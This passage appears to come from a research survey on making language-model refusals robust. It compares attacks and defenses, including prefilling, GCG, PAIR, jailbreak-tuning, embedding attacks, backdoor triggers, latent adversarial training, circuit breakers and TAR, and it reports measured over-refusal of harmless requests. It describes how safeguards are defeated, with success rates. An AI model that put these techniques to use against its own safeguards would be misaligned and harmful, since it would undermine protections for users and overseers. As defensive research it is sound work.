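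Several measurements support this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also fed harmful answers to the base and safety-trained models and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to each next token. The probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than later on.

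This would explain why the three attacks work. Prefilling supplies the opening of a harmful answer, and an optimized suffix makes the model likely to generate that opening. Fine-tuning on harmful answers produces the largest gradients at the first few tokens, because the safety-trained model assigns them very low probability, so their probabilities change fastest. In one run, six training steps raised the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

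### Training a model to recover from a harmful start

If the flaw is that refusals come only at the start, a developer can train the model to refuse later as well. Qi and colleagues assembled 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model on each request followed by its refusal, but half the time they put between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. The training also included ordinary instructions, and the model's general usefulness hardly fell. The table shows the ASR, in percent, on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this recovery training.

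| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Sampling at many different settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning on an obedient persona | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning to plant a backdoor, trigger present | 90.9 | 80.0 |

Recovery training mainly defends against attacks on a model's inputs, and it imitates one of them, prefilling. It cut the success rate of prefilling by 52.5 percentage points and that of fine-tuning on harmful examples by 33.7, a transfer ratio of 0.64. The ratio is 0.49 for the persona attack and 0.21 for the backdoor. Some protection therefore carries over to fine-tuning, but an attacker still succeeds more than half the time.

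The ratios also depend on the fine-tuning settings. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a warmup (smaller steps at the start), the ratio rose to 0.72 for harmful examples but fell to 0.15 for the persona attack and −0.06 for the backdoor. Some of the benefit may also have come from the extra practice at ordinary refusals rather than from the harmful openings.

More recent work has made refusals deeper without this recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer, these models suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as models given standard training on such pairs, and they also resisted prefilling better.

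### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues' other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. Normally, each training step raises the probability of the tokens in the training answers. Their method multiplies the gradient for each token by a weight

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β controls how strict the limit is. At the start r = 1, so w = 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the new model moves away from the original, w shrinks.

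They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely as it was originally, w is 0.02 when β = 2 and 0.89 when β = 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore almost stops raising the probabilities of the second to fifth tokens at that point, but can keep raising those of later tokens.

This cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Google's Gemma. Models could still learn new tasks, though Llama-2's accuracy on math problems after training was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Using β = 0.1 throughout left the attack success rate at 86.2%. Using β = 2 throughout lowered it to 0.5%, but the model then solved only 2.1% of the math problems. These comparisons are good evidence that the first tokens matter. The method depended on a warmup,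 without which the persona attack still succeeded 69.6% of the time.

This remedy protects only against fine-tuning that the defender runs, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary training method instead. It is designed to keep the opening words of the model's responses unchanged, so it adds no protection against jailbreaks.

### A shared weakness or separate mechanisms

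Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of Course I Can!*, tried to repair fine-tuned models by having the original model write the first 15 tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model write the rest. This should work if fine-tuning does its damage only in the first few tokens. The defense cut the ASR from 37–73% to 10–17% against two attacks that train on harmless-looking data to make the model open agreeably. But an attack they devised, which leaves the opening refusal in place, still succeeded 29–60% of the time.

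Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples also changes what a model writes after the opening words of its response. Kazdan and colleagues forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin with a refusal and counted how often it gave a harmful answer anyway. The original model did so 3.67% of the time, compared with 5% after fine-tuning on an obedient persona and 78% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Shallow alignment therefore seems to explain some fine-tuning attacks much better than others.

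Jailbreak-tuning is the most direct evidence of a weakness that both prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks exploit. The attacker adds a jailbreak to the harmful training examples, then uses the same jailbreak when making requests. *Jailbreak-Tuning* tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, two Gemini Flash models and Claude 3 Haiku, with smaller tests on other models. The main attacks hid 100 harmful examples among many more harmless ones. Graders used StrongREJECT to score the answers to 60 requests.

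Fine-tuning GPT-4o on plain harmful examples gave a score of about 0.35. Adding an innocuous instruction about style to the examples roughly doubled the score. Fine-tuning with jailbreaks that set a model's helpfulness against its safety training scored highest, at 0.8 or more. Several strong jailbreaks used only as prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

Jailbreaks that work better as prompts also tend to work better in fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* therefore suggests that developers could look for weaknesses by prompting, which takes few resources, and then train against them to block the worst fine-tuning attacks. If this worked, robustness would transfer from prompts to fine-tuning, but the experiments do not test such a defense. The paper also cautions that the correlation rests on few data points, especially for jailbreaks that work well as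 prompts.

There are two other reasons to doubt that the correlation reflects a single weakness. Jailbreaks that ask for answers in a cipher or a rare language tend to make the answers worse, which could lower their StrongREJECT scores both as prompts and in fine-tuning. On several models, adding meaningless trigger words to the training examples also made fine-tuning more damaging. Such words are not a jailbreak on their own, so a jailbreak's strength as a prompt can't explain the added damage.

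Fine-tuning attacks do not all share the same mechanism. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten harmful examples or ten persona examples. The two resulting models were about equally harmful. They then used simple classifiers, called probes, to check whether the activations at each layer still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. After persona training, the probes worked about as well as on the original model. After training on harmful examples, their accuracy fell sharply beyond layer 19. Training on harmful examples also suppressed refusal words about twice as strongly as persona training did.

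Leong and colleagues forced the attacked models to begin their answers with up to 50 tokens of a refusal, which reduced unsafe answers by only about half. The persona-trained model did worse than the one trained on harmful examples, the reverse of what Kazdan and colleagues found. It's hard to say which result is more typical, because the two groups used different Llama models and different judges, and Kazdan and colleagues trained on up to 5,000 examples instead of ten.

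Leong and colleagues compared fine-tuning attacks only with each other. The best evidence on how they compare with jailbreaks comes from Yi and colleagues, who examined activations at two points in the input. At the end of the user's instruction, the activations mainly indicate whether the request is harmful. After the formatting that follows the instruction, they mainly indicate whether the model will refuse. Fine-tuning weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. ArtPrompt, a jailbreak that disguises key words, had a similar effect. PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the request, also made harmful requests look harmless at the end of the instruction.

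Fine-tuning thus resembles some jailbreaks more than others. A defense that strengthens the link between recognizing harm and refusing might transfer between fine-tuning and ArtPrompt, but it would help less against PAIR, which interferes with the model's recognition of harm. Leong and colleagues' results may be consistent with this, since their probes read the end of the input, where Yi and colleagues found the refusal signal.

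A model that fails to refuse a harmful request can also still recognize, partway through its answer, that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and inserts them in the middle of an answer. The activations at these markers separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and more clearly as the answer gets longer. The model therefore has the information needed for a late refusal even when it would not refuse.

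### One defense for jailbreaks and fine-tuning

Yi and colleagues built a defense for educational chatbots based on the harmfulness signal. It first weakens the words in a prompt that most encourage the model to comply. Classifiers then use the activations at the end of the instruction to estimate whether the request is harmful. If they classify it as harmful, one or two of the model's layers process it with alternative weights trained to produce refusals.

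On Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the defense cut the average ASR across eight jailbreaks and unmodified harmful requests from 75.97% to 11.17%. After fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, the ASR was 14.94% with the defense and 41.95% without it. The defense therefore protected against both kinds of attack, but less than the paper claims. The text reports that Cipher and RandomSearch, two of the strongest jailbreaks, never succeeded, but the paper's table gives ASRs of 36.22% and 13.60%. On InnoSpark-7B, the only one of the three models built for education, the average ASR across five jailbreaks and unmodified requests was still 35.59% with the defense.

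The fine-tuning results also need checking. With the defense in place, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model both have ASRs of 14.94% at one level of harmful data and 16.67% at the other. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

Even if the numbers are right, they don't show what happens when an attacker fine-tunes a model and then jailbreaks it, because Yi and colleagues tested the two attacks separately. They gave the fine-tuned models openly harmful requests, not disguised ones. One part of the defense, the step that weakens words, also helped only against jailbreaks. Removing it raised the success of jailbreaks by at least 10%, but keeping it made the defense against fine-tuning about 2% worse.

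### Classifiers outside the model

A company can also check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. Input and output classifiers are separate programs, often smaller language models such as Meta's Llama Guard, that read each request or answer and block the harmful ones. On a hosted service, every message passes through them, and customers cannot switch them off. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the classifiers' weights, so the same classifier can catch harmful answers whether a jailbreak or a customer's training data caused them.

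A filter that checks a model's answers will still miss some harmful ones. When Kazdan and colleagues used Llama Guard this way, it reduced the success of the older harmless-data attacks about as much as borrowing the first 15 tokens did, but their own attack still succeeded 31–47% of the time.

Screening customers' training data is harder, because the data need not look harmful. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful instructions and 21 of the 100 answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 harmful examples but none of the persona examples. An output classifier avoids this problem because it checks the model's outputs instead of its training data.

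None of this helps once an attacker has the weights, because they can run the model without the classifier. They then succeed as often as if the classifier had never existed, so the transfer ratio is zero. The same is true of borrowed opening tokens and Yi and colleagues' system, which both depend on extra software that the attacker can leave out. Meta publishes Llama Guard for use alongside its open-weight models, but whoever runs the model decides whether to turn it on.

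## Latent adversarial training and circuit breaking

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breaking build a defense into a model's weights. Someone who downloads the model can leave out an external filter, but removing a defense in the weights takes some effort. Both methods target the activations, rather than the prompts, that lead to harmful answers. If many attacks work through the same activations, one defense could cover them all. Both methods protect against many jailbreaks that the developer never trained on, but researchers have found natural-sounding prompts that defeat either method more than 90% of the time.

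### How latent adversarial training works

Adversarial training on prompts is slow because text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't improve a prompt by small adjustments. Activations are continuous, so an attacker can use the gradient to find the small changes that would do the most damage.

LAT splits the model at some layer. The lower part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x), and the upper part, g, turns the activations into an answer. Training repeats three steps:

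1. Run a training example through the lower part to get its activations.
2. Search for a change δ, of length at most ε, that makes the upper part misbehave. The search moves δ a short way along the gradient, shrinks it if it is longer than ε, and repeats.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model behaves well despite it.

The changes are made only during training, and the finished model runs normally. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) re-implements LAT with ε = 6, using 16 search steps and four weight updates in each round.

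Casper and colleagues use an untargeted attack, which pushes the model away from the desired answer y. With θ for the weights and L for the loss, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The inner maximum is the search for δ, and the outer minimum is the training of the weights.

Suppose the upper part of the model refuses whenever the score 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is positive, and a harmful request produces the activations h = (3, 4). The score is 5, so the model refuses. Adding δ = (−3.6, −4.8), which has length 6, lowers the score to −1, and the model complies. A change of length 6 can lower the score by at most 6, so LAT must widen the model's margin of safety by raising the scores of harmful requests above 6.

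A real model can fail to refuse in many ways, and an untargeted attack counts as successful even if it only makes the model produce gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore aim the attack at a specific bad answer ỹ:

min over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

They then train the weights to give the good answer y, as before. This method, called targeted LAT, requires examples of the bad behavior. They usually attack four evenly spaced layers at once and change only the activations at the prompt's tokens.

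Embedding-space adversarial training attacks the model at its lowest level, the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write its loss as

log P(ỹ | x + δ) − log P(y | x + δ)

where x now stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, ỹ for a harmful answer and y for a refusal. The attack raises this difference, and training lowers it.

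### Why training on activations might cover unforeseen attacks

A model may represent a harmful request in Scots Gaelic and the same request inside a science-fiction story similarly if it understands both, even though they have almost no text in common. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that an attack on a model's activations can trigger a failure even if nobody knows an input that would, because activations encode concepts in a compressed and abstract form. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) adds that training at the level of activations may cause more persistent changes than training on inputs.

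The main difficulty with the containment argument is choosing a set of activation changes that includes the effects of real attacks. If jailbreaks work by activating a few shared concepts, a set of moderate size might cover most of the jailbreaks' effects.

Casper and colleagues wanted LAT to protect against inputs that the developer had not foreseen, rather than against attackers who can change activations. Its robustness is therefore meant to transfer from activations to inputs. As a result, most studies of LAT report only attacks on inputs, which isn't enough to calculate a transfer ratio.

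### Untargeted training against backdoors and new attacks

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each further on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random activation changes. The defender didn't know the triggers, the planted responses or the attacks that would follow.

The first model was an image classifier with eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a small patch, and four by a feature that occurs naturally in some pictures. The researchers repeated the training at many strengths, plotted robustness against accuracy on clean images, and scored each method by the area under its best results. LAT improved this area 68% more than adversarial training did for both 18 new kinds of attack and the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% more for the natural-feature backdoors. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, its advantage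 was about 1% for both new attacks and backdoors.

The same eight backdoors were planted in the third model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, in two experiments with different training data. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding-space training in one experiment and worse in the other, so it is hard to predict from these results whether LAT will remove a given backdoor from a language model. The experiments measured the probability the model assigned to certain texts and did not include jailbreaks.

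Some of the training made models less robust. Most of the image classifiers given ordinary adversarial training became more vulnerable to the 18 new attacks. In Llama-2, each of the three methods strengthened the backdoors under some settings, even though the training data contained no triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this.

### Targeted training against jailbreaks

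Sheshadri and colleagues gave the defender more information. In their jailbreak experiments, the training data paired each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal, but included no jailbreak prompts. They compared ordinary refusal training with a version that added embedding-space training and LAT. The table shows the ASR (%) on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding-space training and LAT |
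|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for effective strings of tokens, and a many-shot prompt contains a long series of examples of compliance. The combined training did at least as well as refusal training against every attack, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true success rates may be lower than those in the table, because the researchers read the answers and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were false positives. But they also found by hand that a harmful request disguised as a question about a history lesson could still work.

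The Llama-3 results don't show how much LAT contributed, because no Llama-3 model received only embedding-space training. The Llama-2-7B-Chat experiments include that comparison. The original model's ASR ranged from 8.2% to 27.7% across the five jailbreaks. The version with LAT was the most robust on average, ahead of embedding-space training alone and of R2D2, the defense that trains on GCG suffixes. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of nine measures of robustness and general performance, and complied with 96.2% of harmless requests, versus 93.8% for R2D2.

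LAT also took far less compute than R2D2. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while LAT needed nine times as many. The gap in processor time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much as LAT, because R2D2 can run many of its passes in parallel.

The extra information about bad behavior seems to matter. Untargeted LAT was about as good as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks but much worse against others.

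### Removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown

Sheshadri and colleagues next tried to repair five models that Rando and colleagues had poisoned to give harmful answers when a secret trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The standard repair was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers applied it with and without LAT. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives average scores with the trigger present for the four models that DPO alone improved.

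| Trigger | Poisoned model | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor and left the score at −12.7. In a second set of runs, the researchers also gave the defender rough reconstructions of the triggers made by another team. The fifth model then scored 2.4 with LAT and still −12.7 without it.

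These are large improvements, and LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with DPO alone. But the trigger still made the models' answers worse. Without it, the four repaired models in the table scored between 3.9 and 4.3.

The defender didn't know the trigger but did know that the backdoor unlocked harmful answers, so they aimed LAT at a separate collection of harmful text. A defender who didn't suspect that kind of behavior wouldn't have known what to aim at, which is a reason to doubt the paper's suggestion that LAT solves the problem of Sleeper Agents, models with planted backdoors that survive safety training. The experiments also apply LAT only after poisoning, so they don't show whether a model that had already been through LAT would resist being poisoned.

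### Relearning after unlearning

For unlearning, the defender had the text that the model was supposed to forget. In the first experiment, the standard method trained Llama-2 toward a generic rewrite of the Harry Potter books and away from the original text. LAT added activation changes that helped the model recall the original. When the prompt included a summary of the books, LAT lowered the model's familiarity score, a measure of how much it still knows, from 0.116 to 0.039. In Spanish, the score fell from 0.038 to 0.012. LAT also lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points.

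The second experiment tested robustness to changes in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to make Zephyr-7B unlearn dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the dangerous text, and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's activations on that text toward a random direction. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten text. On average, this relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it.

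LAT therefore gave some protection against fine-tuning, but it didn't clearly slow the relearning. The table shows percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions for two of the comparisons. The original model scored 62.5% in biology and 43.2% in cybersecurity.

| Unlearning method and subject | After unlearning | After relearning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 |
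| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 |

In both comparisons, the LAT model gained at least as many points as the other model, and finished lower because it started lower. It closed a smaller share of its gap partly because that gap was larger. An attacker with more than two examples, or more than 20 steps, might well eliminate the difference.

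### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking changes activations directly, without searching for an attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model on harmful text and on ordinary text that it should continue to process as before. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text for comparison. Let r be the activations of the model in training and r₀ those of the frozen copy. The loss on harmful text is

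L_harm = max(0, r·r₀ / (|r| |r₀|))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between r and r₀. If r₀ = (3, 4) and r has not changed, the loss is 1. If training has moved r to (4, −3), which is at right angles to r₀, the loss is 0. The maximum stops training from pushing r any further. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance that the activations have moved:

L_retain = |r − r₀|

At step t of T, the total loss is

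L = α(1 − t/2T) L_harm + α(t/2T) L_retain

where α is a constant. All the weight is on scrambling harmful activations at first, and by the end the two parts have equal weight.

A safety-trained model normally refuses a harmful request before its activations reach the state that circuit breaking is meant to scramble. Zou and colleagues therefore often remove the request and train on the harmful answer alone. For Llama-3, they also include refusals in the ordinary text so that the model can still refuse. If an attack gets past the refusal, the model tends to produce repetitive or meaningless text.

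"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that the activations that produce a harmful answer do not depend on which attack elicits it, so a defense that targets them should work against any attack. This claim is stronger than the hypothesis behind LAT. The paper's tests supported it at first. The table shows some of the attack success rates (ASRs) reported in the paper, in percent.

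| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breaking | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Changed embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Changed refusal directions | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

Averaged over ten conditions, including requests with no attack, circuit breaking cut the attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1%, but Llama-3 refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. A model trained on one category of harm was less robust in categories that differed more from it.

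The R2D2 column gives a measure of transfer in the other direction, from inputs to activations. R2D2 trains against GCG, and GCG's ASR was 80.9 points lower on the R2D2 model than on the standard Mistral model. The ASR for changed refusal directions was 43.0 points lower, a transfer ratio of 0.53, but the ratio for PAIR was only 0.12. Protection against GCG therefore carried over better to an attack on activations than to PAIR, which is another prompt attack. The comparison is only approximate because the two models were fine-tuned differently.

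### Stronger attacks on circuit breakers

The results for attacks that change embeddings did not hold up. In these attacks, someone with the weights replaces the embeddings of part of the prompt with whatever numbers work best, even if they match no real token. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these results because attacks of unlimited size normally succeed every time.

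Improving the attack's search method and starting point raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. The rate then rose to 100% on both circuit-broken models when the search generated 20 answers for each request and the attack counted as successful if any of them was harmful. Three models without circuit breaking also had a rate of 100%, so the defense had no measurable effect in this test.

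Twenty attempts is generous, but the better search had already passed 50% without them, so the original figures mostly reflected a weak attack. The re-evaluation covered only embeddings, so it did not test whether a stronger attack on the refusal directions would also work. Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks unrealistic against closed models, where users can send only text, but these attacks are a real threat to open-weight models.

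Circuit breaking's loss may also have a weakness, because it constrains activations rather than outputs. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) treat circuit breaking as a leading defense and combine it with training that makes a model prefer useless harmful-sounding answers to useful harmful ones. They warn that the model could then learn to disguise its harmful activations while harmful text remained likely, so they add a direct limit on the probability of that text.

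### Tests with more varied prompts

Other groups have since confirmed that both methods protect against several standard jailbreaks, but not that they protect against attacks in general. Hu and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviors. The table gives ASRs in percent, and the last column counts a behavior as a success if any of the paper's five attacks worked.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
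|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding-space training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breaking | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 |

Best-of-N resubmits a request many times with random alterations. LAT stopped it completely, while circuit breaking left its attack success rate at 56%. Inpainting, which starts from a harmful answer and uses a second language model to write prompts that might naturally have preceded it, nearly always worked against both defenses. This suggests that natural-sounding prompts can move the activations in ways that a search around the original request does not cover.

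Hu and colleagues therefore combine embedding-space training with inpainted prompts, which lowers the ASR to 32% for inpainting and 36% for any attack. Some of this protection is against an attack the model trained on. Training on the inpainted prompts alone gave a more informative result, with an ASR of 23% for inpainting but still 88% for Best-of-N. Training on natural prompts therefore did not protect against random alterations, just as training on embeddings had not protected against natural prompts, although both attacks act on the input.

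In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that LAT also does little to stop CodeChameleon, a jailbreak that hides a request in a programming task. They retrained three models with targeted LAT and graded the answers with StrongREJECT, whose scores are multiplied by 100 here. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LAT cut the score from 49.9 to 6.9 under GCG and from 15.8 to 6.4 for requests in other languages, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 under CodeChameleon. The CodeChameleon score fell about as little on Llama-3 and Mistral.

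They blame the search for δ, which finds only one change aimed at one kind of bad answer. Their alternative learns many changes at an early layer and rewards them for causing large but different shifts at a later one. The reward is the nuclear norm, which is larger when a matrix's columns are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 score 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. With this training, the CodeChameleon score on Qwen fell to 6.3.

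An experiment on the same model supports their explanation. Targeted LAT left the model fairly vulnerable to the 512 activation changes that their method had learned. Training on the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as training on all 512. Training against some activation changes therefore doesn't guarantee robustness even to other activation changes.

Several other variants use a known attack instead of searching for one. ReFAT, one of the methods Chen and colleagues retrained, removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes only the parts of the refusal signal that vary least between examples. On CodeChameleon, ReFAT did little better than targeted LAT. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense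 and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation LAT needs by searching for attacks on a reduced copy of the model, but tests this only on classifiers.

The claim that LAT has few side effects has held up less well than the claim about standard jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues used harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and found that targeted LAT raised the share that Llama-3 refused from 10% to 38%, while their own method raised it to 20%. Yi and colleagues try to correct such refusals while the model is in use, by shifting the activations of these requests toward those of plainly harmless ones. Hu and colleagues also found that LAT lowered compliance on a similar test from 66% to 44%. Compliance was 67% with circuit breaking, but its training data included that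 test.

Attackers can also combine a jailbreak with control over the format of the answer. Many services let users require answers to fit a fixed structure, and an attacker can design a structure that makes the model write harmful content. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) found that circuit breaking helped against the structure alone, but not when the attacker added a jailbreak prompt. According to the paper, the prompt prevents the harmful activations that the defense would scramble from forming, and the required structure then forces the model to write the harmful content step by step. If so, the activations behind a harmful answer do depend on the attack.

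## Defenses trained against fine-tuning, tested with prompts and activation changes

Some defenses train a model to withstand changes to its weights, rather than to its activations as LAT and circuit breaking do, so that a downloaded model stays safe even after harmful fine-tuning. An attacker who fails to fine-tune such a model could still remove its refusal direction or write the start of its answer, and both take much less work. TAR, one of the best-known of these defenses, gives partial protection against refusal ablation but makes the model much less capable. SEAM, which is meant to make harmful training backfire, gives very little protection. Several of these defenses have also held up worse against fine-tuning than first reported, so they sometimes have little robustness to transfer.

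### TAR and simulated attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original so that the next copy will be safer after the same treatment. The simulated attack is the inner loop and the adjustment is the outer loop. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* used inner loops of 64 steps, with 750 outer steps for dangerous knowledge and 100 for refusals. With θ for the weights, the objective is

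min over θ of λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The average is over different simulated attacks, and L_TR measures how unsafe the attacked copy is. L_retain protects the model's general ability. It is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance that the activations on that text have moved. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

Computing the exact gradient of L_TR would require tracing how all 64 attack steps depend on the starting weights, which takes too much computation. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1 and the attack moves it to 3, where the gradient of L_TR is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, TAR changes the original weight to 0.95. This treats the attack as if it always added 2, although an attack starting from 0.95 might add a different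 amount.

TAR's results depend heavily on the choice of L_TR. For dangerous knowledge, TAR worked better when L_TR trained the attacked copy toward maximum entropy (predictions spread evenly over the possible next words) than when it maximized the attacker's own loss. With the latter, the model learned to make the loss spike for the first few steps of the attack, before it came back down. For refusals, L_TR is a DPO loss that trains the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

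In the first results for dangerous knowledge, TAR resisted fine-tuning much better than the unlearning method RMU. Averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with RMU, and 70.5% with no defense. TAR's advantage was smaller for refusals. After fine-tuning, the average ASR in the paper's table was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training, a smaller gap than the paper's text gives. Circuit breaking, a defense built on activations, did worse than either at 84.8%, so it gave this model no protection against fine-tuning.

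### SEAM and opposed gradients

SEAM lets the attacker train the model but tries to ensure that the training ruins it. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. SEAM minimizes the cosine of the angle between them:

L_SD = g_h·g_b / (|g_h| |g_b|)

Suppose g_h = (3, 4) and g_b = (4, 3), so the cosine is 0.96. If an attacker takes a downhill step of 0.01 times g_h, the harmful loss falls by about 0.25 and the ordinary loss by about 0.24, so the model gets better at both harmful and ordinary tasks. If SEAM turns g_b to (−4, −3), the cosine is −0.96 and the same step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.24, so the model becomes less useful as it becomes more compliant with harmful requests.

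A short attack might do too little damage to matter, so SEAM also raises the model's loss on harmful answers before release, according to *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduced the method. The attacker then needs more steps, and each step does more damage. SEAM preserves ordinary behavior by training the model on refusals.

### Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine and Booster prepare the model for small disturbances instead of whole attacks. Vaccine searches for activation changes δ, up to a length ρ, that most disrupt the model's safe answers, and trains the model to give those answers anyway:

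min over θ of max over |δ| ≤ ρ of L_align(h + δ)

This formula is almost the same as the one for LAT, but in Vaccine δ imitates the drift in activations that harmful fine-tuning causes. Vaccine trains for robustness to activation changes as a way of resisting weight changes.

Booster simulates a single harmful training step of fixed length α and penalizes the progress that the attacker makes:

L = L_align(θ) + λ (L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − α g_h / |g_h|))

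A small step by the attacker lowers the harmful loss by about α|g_h|. If g_h = (3, 4) and α = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.5. If Booster's training shrinks g_h to (0.3, 0.4), the same step lowers the loss by about 0.05. Booster makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, but the loss may become steep again if the attacker moves further from them.

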